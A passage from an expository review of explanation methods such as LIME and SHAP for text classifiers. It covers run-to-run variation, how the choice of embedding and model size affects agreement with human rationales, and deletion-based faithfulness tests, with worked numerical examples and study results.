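*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME with four other methods. The classifier, a successor to BERT, sorted medical abstracts into five categories without training on labeled abstracts. The team chose one correctly classified abstract from each category, took the 20 tokens with the largest scores under each method, and computed the Jaccard index for all ten pairs of methods.

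| Category of the abstract | SHAP and LIME | Average of all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular diseases | 0.529 | 0.28 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.352 | 0.30 |
| Neoplasms (tumors) | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| Nervous system diseases | 0.200 | 0.24 |
| General conditions | 0.136 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The index for SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.136, which corresponds to 3 shared words out of 22, to 0.529, or 9 out of 17. Two lists of 20 different words cannot give exactly these values, so the lists must have been shorter, perhaps because the team merged repeated tokens. The mean was 0.31, but with only five abstracts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.50. For comparison, two random lists of 13 words from a text with 100 different words would have an index of about 0.07.

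SHAP and LIME agreed most on average. Two methods that use the network's gradients had the next highest agreement, at 0.30. One combines the gradients with the embeddings, and the other combines them with the attention weights. SHAP and the attention-based method agreed least, at 0.19. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that similar methods agree more. However, LIME and occlusion both work by removing or masking words, and their agreement index was only 0.23, lower than the 0.28 for LIME and the embedding-based gradient method. The comparison used five abstracts, so differences this small mean little.

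They also conclude that methods agree more in categories where the classifier is more accurate. The classifier was right on only 6% of abstracts about general conditions, the category where the methods agreed least. But with only one abstract per category, we cannot tell whether a difference in agreement comes from the category or from that particular abstract.

Some of the disagreement between LIME and SHAP may be random error. The team used one fixed seed (the number that determines the random draws) and 1,000 altered texts per explanation. The paper describes 1,000 as well above the libraries' defaults, but LIME's default for text is 5,000. SHAP's scores can also vary when software estimates them by sampling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports low rank correlations between runs for sampled SHAP explanations of BERT. Running LIME again with a second seed and comparing the two sets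 of explanations would have shown how much of the gap between LIME and SHAP was due to chance.

Methods can also disagree without any random error, because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "tumor" or "carcinoma" and 0 otherwise, and the text being explained contains both. Occlusion gives each word a score of 0, since removing either one alone doesn't change the output. SHAP gives each word 0.5, and LIME gives both words positive weights because some of its altered copies of the text lack both. An oncologist would probably reject occlusion's explanation and accept the other two, although all three describe the same classifier. In a real case, one can't tell from the disagreement alone which method, if any, is faithful.

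### How a verdict can change when the model has not

Suppose LIME explains why a classifier labeled a chemistry abstract "modeling", and two runs give these invented weights:

| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| simulation | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| potential | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| molecular | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| energy | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| bond | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| result | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| sample | 0.018 | 0.021 |

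No weight changes by more than 0.003 between the two runs. But if LIME reports only five words, the second run replaces "molecular" and "bond" with "result" and "sample". The two lists then share three of their seven distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.43. A chemist who rejects any explanation containing a vague word like "result" would accept the first list and reject the second.

Scores based on rationales marked beforehand can change in the same way. In the earlier ten-word example, swapping the words LIME ranks fourth and fifth would raise token F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

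The share of explanations that an expert accepts varies less between runs than the verdicts on individual texts. For example, the chemist might accept the explanations for 60 of 100 abstracts in every run, for 20 in no run, and for the other 20 in half of the runs. Two runs would then give different verdicts on ten abstracts on average, but about three quarters of runs would have an overall acceptance rate between 68% and 72%. So variation between runs may have little effect on an average over many texts but still make it risky to draw conclusions from a single explanation.

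### Reporting the variation

Researchers should report the software version, the number of altered copies, the kernel width, the number of words shown and whether they removed stop words. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) also recommends fixing the random seed or sampling deterministically. A fixed seed lets others reproduce an explanation but doesn't make it more accurate, because it only selects one of the many possible results.

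Researchers can measure the variation by repeating each explanation with different seeds. Tan and colleagues used ten seeds, which gives 45 pairs of runs, and averaged the Jaccard index over the pairs. Burger and colleagues prefer rank-biased overlap because the Jaccard index ignores order. Rank-biased overlap compares two ranked lists and gives more weight to the top places.

If the lists differ too much, the simplest solution is to use more copies. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a way to choose the number automatically, increasing it until the selected features are stable. Averaging the weights from ten runs of 5,000 copies gives about the same precision as one run of 50,000.

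If experts have marked rationales beforehand, repeating the comparison takes little extra work, and the study can report the mean score and its range across runs, separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of texts. Having experts judge finished explanations takes much more of their time. A reasonable compromise is to show the expert averaged explanations for all the texts, and explanations from several single runs for a random subset, without saying which are which. Testing a second kernel width and a second attribution method would show whether the result depends on those choices, which repeated runs cannot show.

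## Comparisons across embeddings and language models

In the chemistry study, the expert accepted more explanations when the classifier used BERT than when it used LDA or word2vec. Switching embeddings changes many things at once, so this result does not by itself show that better embeddings lead to more sensible explanations. Some effects of the switch on LIME follow from simple algebra.

### What deleting a word does to an averaged vector

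Suppose a text has n words, and the classifier represents it by the average d of their vectors. The vectors add up to nd. Deleting a word w with vector v_w leaves a sum of nd − v_w over n − 1 words, so the new average is

d′ = (nd − v_w) / (n − 1)

Subtracting the old average gives the shift:

d′ − d = (nd − v_w − (n − 1)d) / (n − 1) = (d − v_w) / (n − 1)

The average moves directly away from the deleted word, by a small fraction of the distance between them. If a word occurs m times, LIME removes every occurrence and the average shifts by m(d − v_w)/(n − m), where d is the original average, v_w is the word's vector and n is the number of words in the text. In the 37-word abstract about the decomposing compound, "decomposition" occurs three times, so deleting it moves the average by 3/34 (9%) of that distance, compared with 3% for a word that occurs once.

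A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, multiplies d by a list of coefficients c and adds a constant b. The result is the log-odds of the label, λ(text) = b + c·d. Let λ(w) be the log-odds it would give to a text consisting only of the word w. Deleting w then changes the log-odds by

(λ(text) − λ(w)) / (n − 1)

LIME deletes about half of the words in a typical copy, so each surviving word counts for more than it does in the full text. Working through LIME's regression for this classifier, with all words different and the default kernel width, gives a weight of roughly

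1.8 × p(1 − p) × (λ(w) − λ(text)) / n

where p is the probability of the label, and p(1 − p) converts a small change in log-odds into a change in probability. The table gives numbers for a text with log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73) that contains a very strong word, with log-odds of 4 (0.98 on its own).

| Words in the text | Change in log-odds if the word goes | Change in probability | Approximate LIME weight |
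|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.158 | −0.032 | 0.052 |
| 37 | −0.083 | −0.017 | 0.028 |
| 200 | −0.015 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | −0.003 | −0.0006 | 0.001 |

In a text of 1,000 words, even a word that would determine the label by itself barely affects the prediction. The random error in LIME's weights also shrinks as texts get longer, but only with the square root of their length, so the ranking of words becomes less reliable. This would happen even if the classifier relied on exactly the words an expert would choose.

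Under the formula, LIME can also give a negative weight to a word that favors the label. For example, a word with log-odds of 0.5 lowers the average in a text with average log-odds of 1. An expert might wonder why a relevant word counts against the right label.

### Forests, topic mixtures and context

A random forest responds to a small shift in the embedding differently from a linear classifier. Each tree compares individual numbers in the embedding with thresholds, so the output changes only if the shift crosses a threshold.

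Suppose a tree checks whether one number in the averaged vector is above 0.10. In a 37-word text, that number averages 0.14 across the words, and for one word it is 0.50. Deleting that word lowers the average to 0.13, which is still above the threshold, so occlusion gives the word a score of zero. LIME can detect the word's effect because it deletes more words at a time. If the other words' values have a standard deviation of 0.3, copies with 18 words left fall below the threshold about 16% of the time when they include the word and 28% of the time when they don't. LIME therefore gives the word a positive weight, but that weight depends on the classifier's output for texts with half their words missing.

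Mardaoui and Garreau showed that when a tree splits directly on the presence of words, LIME gives larger weights to the words near its root. This simple rule doesn't hold for a tree that splits on averaged vectors, because every word contributes to every number in the average.

With LDA, deleting a word can have a disproportionate effect. Suppose LDA attributes 12 of the 37 words to a topic about reactions, which is 32% of the text. Removing the three occurrences of "decomposition" leaves 9 of 34, or 26%. But LDA also uses the topic mixture to assign ambiguous words to topics, so with less evidence for reactions it may move words like "surface" and "energy" to other topics. If four words move, the share falls to 15%. This may partly explain why LIME gave "decomposition" such a large weight with LDA.

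With BERT, the shift has an extra term:

d′ − d = (d − v_w) / (n − 1) + the average change in the remaining words' vectors

The extra term does not necessarily shrink as the text gets longer. In a 37-word text, it is as large as the first term if the remaining vectors move in a common direction by an average of 3% of the distance between d and v_w. LIME's weight for "bond" therefore includes the effect of "bond" on its neighbors' vectors. This could make explanations more sensible if "bond" helps BERT represent the meaning of "break", but it could also make them less sensible, because LIME's deletions leave BERT with broken sentences. Averaged word2vec vectors and LDA avoid this problem because they ignore word order.

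### Exact scores for averaged embeddings

For a linear classifier on averaged vectors, there is no need to estimate word scores from random deletions. The log-odds of a text is exactly the average of the log-odds of its words:

λ(text) = (λ(w₁) + … + λ(w_n)) / n

*Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues, 2024) presents SMER (Self-model Rated Entities), a method that scores each word by running the classifier on that word alone. The scores account for the whole prediction without sampling or a second model.

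The SMER experiments used abstracts of coronavirus-related papers. A logistic regression on averaged word2vec vectors predicted whether a paper would get more citations than the median. For each explanation method, the researchers ranked words by their importance across the whole collection, deleted the top one, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. A larger area under the curve of probability change against words deleted means the method found more influential words.

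| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| SMER | 0.50 |
| LIME, averaged over abstracts | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree imitating the classifier | 0.27 |
| LIME, combined in a different way | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

LIME did almost as well as SMER, the exact method, when the team combined its explanations in one way, and about half as well when they combined them in another. Based on the algebra, most of this difference probably comes from how the explanations were combined. Within one abstract, LIME's weight for a word that occurs once rises with λ(w), so apart from random error, LIME should rank such words in nearly the same order as SMER. These results measure rankings for a whole collection, not LIME's accuracy on a single text.

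One of the authors, a bioscientist, also examined the highest-scoring words. Among those that first appeared in 2021 or later were "omicron", several codes for virus variants and the names of antibody drugs. The bioscientist found these sensible, but the classifier did not need to learn each word from labeled abstracts. It gave a score of 0.99 to an antiviral drug that first appeared in the collection in 2022, after all of its labeled training examples. The score came from the embedding, which had placed the drug close to other words from successful papers. Because an embedding leads to similar scores for related terms, it can produce explanations full of plausible technical terms, whether or not each term was informative in the training data.

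SMER's guarantee does not extend to most of the classifiers that experts have judged. With a random forest, the output is no longer an average over words. With BERT, a word on its own has a different vector from the same word in a sentence. Dvořáčková and colleagues suggest averaging a word's BERT vectors from every sentence where it occurs into one fixed vector. This restores the guarantee but loses the context that makes BERT different.

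### GloVe and BERT on the same tasks

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues compared three classifiers on the same texts and human rationales. The first two were a CNN (convolutional neural network), which looks for patterns in short runs of neighboring words, and an LSTM. Both started from GloVe, an embedding that, like word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector. The third was BERT, trained further on each task. The table shows mean average precision (MAP) for LIME and for gradient × input, which multiplies each input number by the output's sensitivity to it. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

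| Task | Classifier | Classification F1 | MAP, LIME | MAP, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | BERT | 0.892 | 0.465 | 0.624 |
| | CNN | 0.768 | 0.466 | 0.580 |
| | LSTM | 0.793 | 0.429 | 0.511 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0.856 | 0.127 | 0.193 |
| | CNN | 0.773 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| | LSTM | 0.567 | 0.089 | 0.110 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.774 |
| | CNN | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.774 |
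| | LSTM | 0.727 | 0.638 | 0.697 |

LIME explanations of BERT and the CNN match human rationales almost equally well on all three tasks, even though BERT's F1 on e-SNLI is 12 points higher. With gradient × input, BERT's explanations match clearly better than the CNN's on e-SNLI and film reviews, but no better on tweets. A study that used only one of these methods could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

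Atanasova and colleagues write that the CNN and LSTM always scored lower than BERT, and they take this as a sign that better classifiers agree more with people. Their detailed results don't fully support this. On tweets, the CNN scored higher than BERT with six of the nine explanation methods, and its best score was 0.816, compared with 0.774 for BERT.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to agreement when comparing the CNN and LSTM. The LSTM was more accurate on e-SNLI, but its explanations agreed less with the human rationales. On tweets the two were equally accurate, but LIME's score was 0.10 higher for the CNN. Both used GloVe, so the network on top of the embedding seems to matter more for LIME than the choice between GloVe and BERT. However, the team tuned the number of embedding dimensions separately, which may explain some of the difference. The CNN's vectors had 300 dimensions on every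 task, while the LSTM's had 100 on e-SNLI and film reviews and 50 on tweets.

A smaller change to the encoder affected agreement less. *Convolution-enhanced Evolving Attention Networks* (2022) tested a version of BERT in which each layer's attention builds on the previous layer's. On the ERASER benchmark, agreement for LIME explanations rose from 0.280 to 0.313 on film reviews, from 0.291 to 0.307 on FEVER, from 0.208 to 0.221 on MultiRC and from 0.544 to 0.552 on CoS-E. Accuracy also rose slightly on all four datasets. The baseline figures are identical to those DeYoung and colleagues published in 2019, so the study may not have rerun the baseline under the same conditions. On CoS-E, even the improved agreement is lower than random word scores achieve.

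### The same architecture with different pre-training

BERT differs from GloVe in architecture, size and training text. Stevens and Su (2020), in *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing*, held the architecture constant. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, trained for five times as long on ten times as much data, and SciBERT, trained on academic papers.

The task was to predict whether a sentence from a scientific paper needed editing. Professional editors had already corrected the sentences, so the text they changed served as the rationale without further annotation. Stevens and Su used 1,321 sentences with a corrected spelling mistake and 6,741 from which the editor had only deleted text. This kind of rationale is unusually trustworthy because a correction such as "descripted" to "described" leaves little doubt about why the sentence needed editing.

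They did not use LIME. They scored words by the attention they received in the network's last layer, by gradient × input, and by the absolute value of gradient × input. The measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which for a single word is 1 if the explanation ranks the editor's word first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. These are the results for spelling mistakes:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | SciBERT |
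|---|---|---|---|
| Classification F1 | 82.1% | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| Attention | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.739 |
| Gradient × input | 0.407 | 0.310 | 0.475 |
| Absolute gradient × input | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.670 |

RoBERTa's extra training did not help. SciBERT was the best classifier, but it ranked last when Stevens and Su used attention and first when they used gradient × input. They found that SciBERT's earlier layers attended strongly to spelling mistakes, and suggest that this was less necessary in its last layer. If so, SciBERT's low score reflects which layer they examined rather than which words the model used. LIME would avoid this problem because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

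In RaVE, kappa was nearly the same for general BERT and the two legal versions, so specialized pre-training did not clearly improve lawyers' agreement with the explanations. These results give little reason to be confident that a chemistry version of BERT would produce explanations that chemists like better.

### Larger models

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a successor to BERT, ranging from 22 million to 304 million parameters. On 100 texts from each dataset, they compared the words LIME ranked highest with human highlights, using intersection over union (IoU). The standard errors for IoU were between 0.012 and 0.017.

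| Model size | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: IoU | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 33.1% | 0.233 |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 33.6% | 0.231 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 35.9% | 0.235 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 37.8% | 0.230 |

Larger models were more accurate, but agreement did not improve. The accuracy gains were modest, especially on e-SNLI, where even the smallest model was right 92% of the time. With 100 texts, a change in IoU of less than about 0.04 would also have been hard to detect, so the results rule out a large improvement in agreement but not a small one.

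The IoU scores don't establish Heyen and colleagues' conclusion that LIME's explanations are to some extent misaligned with how the larger models work. Agreement would also stay flat if LIME described every model correctly and the larger ones used words that people had not marked. The largest model scored highest on the paper's own test of faithfulness, which measures how far the prediction changes without the highlighted words.

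In a wider comparison, *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) found that agreement tended to fall as model size increased. They trained 16 models on two sentiment datasets and on CoS-E, and compared the models' explanations with words that crowdworkers had marked. They used two explanation methods that draw on the network's internals: attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words.

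With attention rollout, token F1 fell significantly as models got larger on all three datasets. With LRP, it fell significantly on one sentiment dataset and rose significantly on CoS-E. The 16 models came from several families, so their designs and pre-training varied along with their size. Heyen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only one family.

Jakobsen and colleagues also report higher agreement for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. But their results are weak evidence that distillation helps, because the four distilled models they tested scored 0.36, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, and the average for all 16 models was 0.29.

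The results also depended on which annotators supplied the rationales. On the sentiment datasets, most models agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnic group.

### Language models as classifiers

People now often classify texts by prompting a large language model instead of training a separate classifier. The model can also generate an explanation of its own answer.

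*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and compared the edits with human rationales. Larger models made edits that matched the rationales better and succeeded more often in changing the prediction, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success. This is the opposite of the trend in the older studies of LIME and attention, but it does not show that LIME's explanations would also improve with size. Larger models may have learned more about which words people consider important, and may use this when asked for an explanation.

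Better classification did not guarantee better agreement either. Brandl and Eberle asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to find signs of forced labor in news articles. Llama3.1 had an average F1 of 0.64 across the four signs they used and Gemma3 only 0.52, yet Gemma3's self-explanations agreed most with the human rationales overall. The agreement scores again cover only correctly classified texts, which may favor a weak classifier.

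Agreement depended more on the sign of forced labor than on the model. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 for "abuse of vulnerability" and from 0.21 to 0.48 for "excessive overtime". Articles about overtime contain keywords like "hours" and "day", which both people and models can find easily. The results of comparing embeddings on a task with clear keywords may therefore not hold for a task without them.

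Brandl and Eberle also applied LRP and gradient × input to the same models. Both methods often gave the highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens the input, or to details like "Reuters" and "https". Stop words made up 12–25% of their top words, compared with 34–39% for the human rationales. Some of these tokens may matter to the network's calculations even though no expert would mark them. Someone using LIME on such a model can avoid highlighting the instructions by deleting words only from the article, but the explanation then won't show any influence the instructions have.

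LIME's deletions also cause problems for models that rely on fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) therefore uses a language model to write natural-sounding variants of the text instead of deleting words. Its scores for agreement with human rationales were 34% higher than ordinary LIME's on film-review sentences, 87% higher on HateXplain and 135% higher on a test of grammatical acceptability.

The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give 0.5. On film reviews, LIME-LLM reached 0.681, so ordinary LIME must have scored about 0.51, barely better than chance. On grammatical acceptability, a 135% increase is possible only if ordinary LIME scored below 0.43, since the maximum is 1. The large percentages therefore partly reflect a very weak baseline. In the 2020 comparison, LIME did much better than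 chance on other short texts. LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients on film reviews was much smaller, at 0.681 against 0.665.

If the broken text that LIME creates by removing words distorts explanations of BERT more than explanations of averaged word vectors, comparing embeddings with ordinary LIME could make BERT look worse than it is.

### What else changed in the chemistry comparison

Puerto and colleagues used the same abstracts and the same type of classifier for all three embeddings, which rules out some alternative explanations for their result. But several other things changed along with the embedding.

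The classifiers made different mistakes, and people tend to agree less with explanations of wrong predictions. In the spelling test, SciBERT's attention scored 0.830 when the model classified the sentence correctly and 0.442 when it did not. Suppose a chemist accepts 85% of explanations for right predictions and 45% for wrong ones. A classifier with 80% accuracy would then have an agreement score of 77%, and one with 65% accuracy would have 71%. A 15-point difference in accuracy would therefore produce only a 6-point difference in agreement, much less than the 19-point gap between BERT and word2vec.

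A classifier's confidence affects the size of LIME's weights, and therefore how stable the list of top words is. In the abstract about the decomposing compound, the top weight was five times as large with LDA as with BERT, so BERT's list would have been less stable if the random errors were similar. This noise would usually lower a classifier's agreement score, so BERT's lead might have been larger if LIME had used more perturbed copies of each abstract, but the study does not report enough to tell.

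The embeddings were also trained on different amounts of text. Unlike BERT, word2vec seems to have been trained only on the team's own abstracts, since the team chose the length of its vectors by cross-validation. A few hundred abstracts are very little text for learning what words mean, which may explain word2vec's low score. Word2vec vectors trained on a large collection of chemistry papers might have done much better.

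BERT was also at a disadvantage because it had been trained on complete sentences but received only nouns and verbs, in strings like "decomposition study use theory decomposition reaction". This removed much of the context that BERT is designed to use. However, removing the other words also prevented LIME from highlighting ones like "of" and "not", which an expert would probably have rejected as too vague. The filtering could therefore have either raised or lowered BERT's agreement score.

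Agreement can also depend on how a classifier is trained, so it can differ between classifiers that use the same type of embedding. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) trained several versions of BERT partly on human rationales. This made LIME and SHAP explanations of BERT-Large match the rationales better, with only a small loss of accuracy.

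### A design that would isolate the embedding

A better experiment would change one property of the embedding at a time. Five versions would be enough to separate the main possibilities:

| Word vectors | Text used for pre-training | Does the vector depend on context? |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, small | The chemistry abstracts | No |
| word2vec, large | A large general collection | No |
| BERT, one average vector per word | The same general collection | No |
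| BERT | The same general collection | Yes |
| SciBERT | Scientific papers | Yes |

Comparing the two versions of word2vec would show how much the pre-training text matters. Comparing the two versions of BERT would show the effect of context, because they have the same pre-training and number of dimensions. One of them uses fixed vectors, produced by the averaging that Dvořáčková and colleagues proposed. If it did as well as ordinary BERT, context would not explain BERT's success in the chemistry study. Comparing BERT with SciBERT would show whether scientific pre-training helps.

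Every version should receive the complete abstracts and the same tuning effort. Both logistic regression and a random forest would be worth using. Logistic regression gives exact word scores for the three versions with fixed vectors, so researchers could check whether a poor match with the experts comes from the classifier or from errors in LIME. Repeating the training with several seeds, as Atanasova and colleagues did, would show whether the differences between versions are larger than those between two runs of the same classifier.

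The classifiers will still make different mistakes, so explaining the experts' label in every case would keep the comparison fair. Researchers should also report results for the abstracts that every version classifies correctly, although these will be easier than average. LIME may need more copies for some embeddings than for others to give stable top words.

The experts should mark their rationales first, and then judge finished explanations without knowing which embedding produced them. The study would need about 200 abstracts, rather than 86, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in acceptance between two embeddings, assuming that the verdicts differ on a quarter of the abstracts.

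Running LIME with both deletions and fluent replacements would also help. If BERT beat its fixed-vector version only with fluent replacements, the broken text left by deletions would be obscuring the benefit of context.

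## Tests of whether the highlighted words drive the prediction

Agreement scores compare an explanation with a person's opinion, not with the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement therefore cannot measure faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model did. People need the explanation because they don't know what the model did, so they can't tell whether the explanation is faithful.

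Experts who mark rationales beforehand choose the words that a model ought to use, so scoring explanations by their overlap with those words favours explanations of models that behave as the experts hope. This makes overlap a poor standard for judging explanations of a model's errors, which users may most want to understand.

### Two classifiers with the same prediction

Suppose two classifiers each give a chemistry abstract a probability of 0.9 for "modeling". The first relies on the word "simulation". The second relies on "Elsevier" in the copyright line, because most of the modeling abstracts in its training data came from that publisher. Without its favorite word, each gives a probability of 0.2. A chemist sees an explanation that highlights one of the two words:

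| The classifier uses | The explanation highlights | Chemist's verdict | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | simulation | accept | yes |
| simulation | Elsevier | reject | no |
| Elsevier | simulation | accept | no |
| Elsevier | Elsevier | reject | yes |

The expert's verdict depends only on the highlighted word, so it is the same whichever classifier made the prediction. Half of the accepted explanations are unfaithful, and half of the rejected ones are faithful. Deleting "simulation" from the abstract distinguishes the two classifiers, because the first one's probability falls by 0.7 and the second one's does not change.

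The third row describes the dangerous case. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. The judge would probably be better off with no explanation.

LIME queries the classifier, so it should usually highlight "Elsevier" for the second classifier. An expert's approval of LIME's output is then some evidence that the classifier uses sensible words, but only if there is other reason to think LIME works on that kind of classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the approval itself cannot provide that reason.

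*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because it makes explanations more persuasive whether or not they are true. This seems too strong for a hospital that only wants a display its doctors can read, but it is a fair worry about methods like ExpNet, which is trained on human rationales to choose which words to highlight.

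### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most common tests of faithfulness for highlighted words check what happens to the prediction when the classifier sees only those words, or everything except those words. DeYoung and colleagues included both tests in the ERASER benchmark. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text, p(R) the probability on the highlighted words alone, and p(x∖R) the probability on the text without them. Then

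sufficiency = p(x) − p(R)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖R)

According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful rationale should score low on sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction, and high on comprehensiveness, because removing those words should greatly change the prediction.

Having one score where low is good and one where high is good is confusing, so *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the first. It also sets negative differences to zero:

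sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R))

A further refinement compares both scores with those for a blank text, on which the classifier gives a probability of p(∅). As long as none of the differences is negative, the normalized scores simplify to

normalized sufficiency = (p(R) − p(∅)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

normalized comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x∖R)) / (p(x) − p(∅))

The first is the share of the probability gap between the empty text and the full text that the highlighted words recover on their own. The second is the share of that gap lost when the highlighted words are removed from the full text. For the earlier three-word text, "simulated bond cleavage", the classifier gave "modeling" a probability of 0.85 on the full text and 0.25 on the empty text, a gap of 0.60.

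| Highlighted | Probability on these words alone | Probability without them | Normalized sufficiency | Normalized comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulated | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| bond | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| cleavage | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| simulated, bond | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

LIME's top word, "simulated", does much better than the other two on both scores. Highlighting two words does better still, and highlighting the entire text would score 1 on both. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only if the methods highlight about the same amount of text.

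These tests don't require an expert, and they work as well on wrong predictions as on right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, as these tests do. Any explanation simplifies the model, so they expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found and that demanding one would only produce a series of counterexamples.

Researchers can also run the tests on the expert's rationale. If the classifier keeps its prediction when given only the words the expert marked, and changes it when those words are removed, it probably uses them, even if LIME highlights others. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out that human rationales need not do well on these tests, and that the scores depend on the model. A benchmark that measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness as well as agreement with people can therefore give an explanation lower scores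 on the first two for matching human rationales more closely.

### What deletion tests can miss

Deletion tests share a weakness with LIME because both use texts with most of their words missing, which are unlike anything in the training data. In the table above, the classifier gives "cleavage" alone a lower probability than an empty text. That might mean "cleavage" counts against "modeling", or only that the classifier behaves erratically on one-word texts. A low score can therefore come from a bad explanation or from a classifier that handles fragments badly.

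Deletion tests are also somewhat circular for LIME, because LIME itself works by deleting words. If a classifier reacts to broken sentences in a way it never reacts to intact ones, LIME's explanation will reflect that reaction and a deletion test will confirm the explanation.

The other weakness appears when a text contains redundant evidence. In the earlier example, either "tumor" or "carcinoma" was enough for an output of 1, and the text contained both. An explanation that highlights only "tumor" has perfect sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0, because "carcinoma" keeps the output at 1 after "tumor" is removed. This makes "tumor" look unimportant. Highlighting both words solves the problem here, but a long document may repeat the same evidence in twenty places.

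Both weaknesses come from the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind all tests of this kind, but they do not endorse it.

### Five words from a radiology report

Redundancy may explain an odd result with medical reports. Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, trained Dutch versions of BERT to tell why a patient with multiple sclerosis had an MRI scan. The possible reasons were an initial diagnosis, checking the disease's progression, or monitoring for complications. For each of 823 reports, three methods picked the five words most important to the prediction. The team then measured accuracy using only those words, and again using everything else. These are the results for BERTje, the most accurate of the classifiers:

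| | SHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the five words | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Without the five words | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Always answering "progression" would be right 65% of the time. Classification using only the five words SHAP highlighted was almost as accurate as with the whole report, yet removing those words lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. Rietberg and colleagues conclude that the five words are important and sufficient, but that the rest of the report contains enough information to replace them. That is plausible, since a radiologist who compares a scan with an earlier one will probably mention the comparison more than once.

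They draw the same conclusion about LIME, but it is harder to accept because accuracy fell by 14 points when only LIME's words were used. That drop is more than half the difference between the original accuracy and 65%.

The methods also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. SHAP did best when the classifier was given only the highlighted words, but when those words were removed, accuracy fell least for SHAP and most for integrated gradients. A researcher who ran only one test could recommend either method, depending on which test it was.

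For SHAP and LIME, accuracy with only the five words is within two points of accuracy without them for all three versions of BERT. That would be a surprising coincidence, so something else that differs between the methods, such as how the software prepared the shortened reports, may have affected both accuracies. A baseline with five random words would have helped to check this. Accuracy also misses changes in a classifier's confidence, which can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the label.

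The study is still useful because a radiologist assessed the same highlights. For each label, the radiologist listed words that were valid reasons, words that might be valid depending on context, and irrelevant words such as "MRI". For BERTje, words in the first two groups received 56% of the weight in SHAP's explanations and 54% in LIME's. The two methods were almost equally good by the radiologist's standard, but the classifier did far better with SHAP's five words than with LIME's. Similarly, among the DeBERTa models discussed earlier, the one with the best faithfulness score was not the one that agreed most with people.

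### Court cases judged by a computer and by a lawyer

Namazov and colleagues ran deletion tests on a classifier's explanations and had a lawyer judge the same explanations. They trained a version of LegalBERT to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The dataset had 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and the model reached an F1 score of 0.77.

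They compared two methods that extract passages as the explanation. MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation) learns a mask, which gives each token a number for how much of it to hide. It adjusts the mask step by step so that the classifier makes the same prediction from the visible text but not from the hidden text. The adjustments also keep the visible text short and give neighboring tokens similar values.

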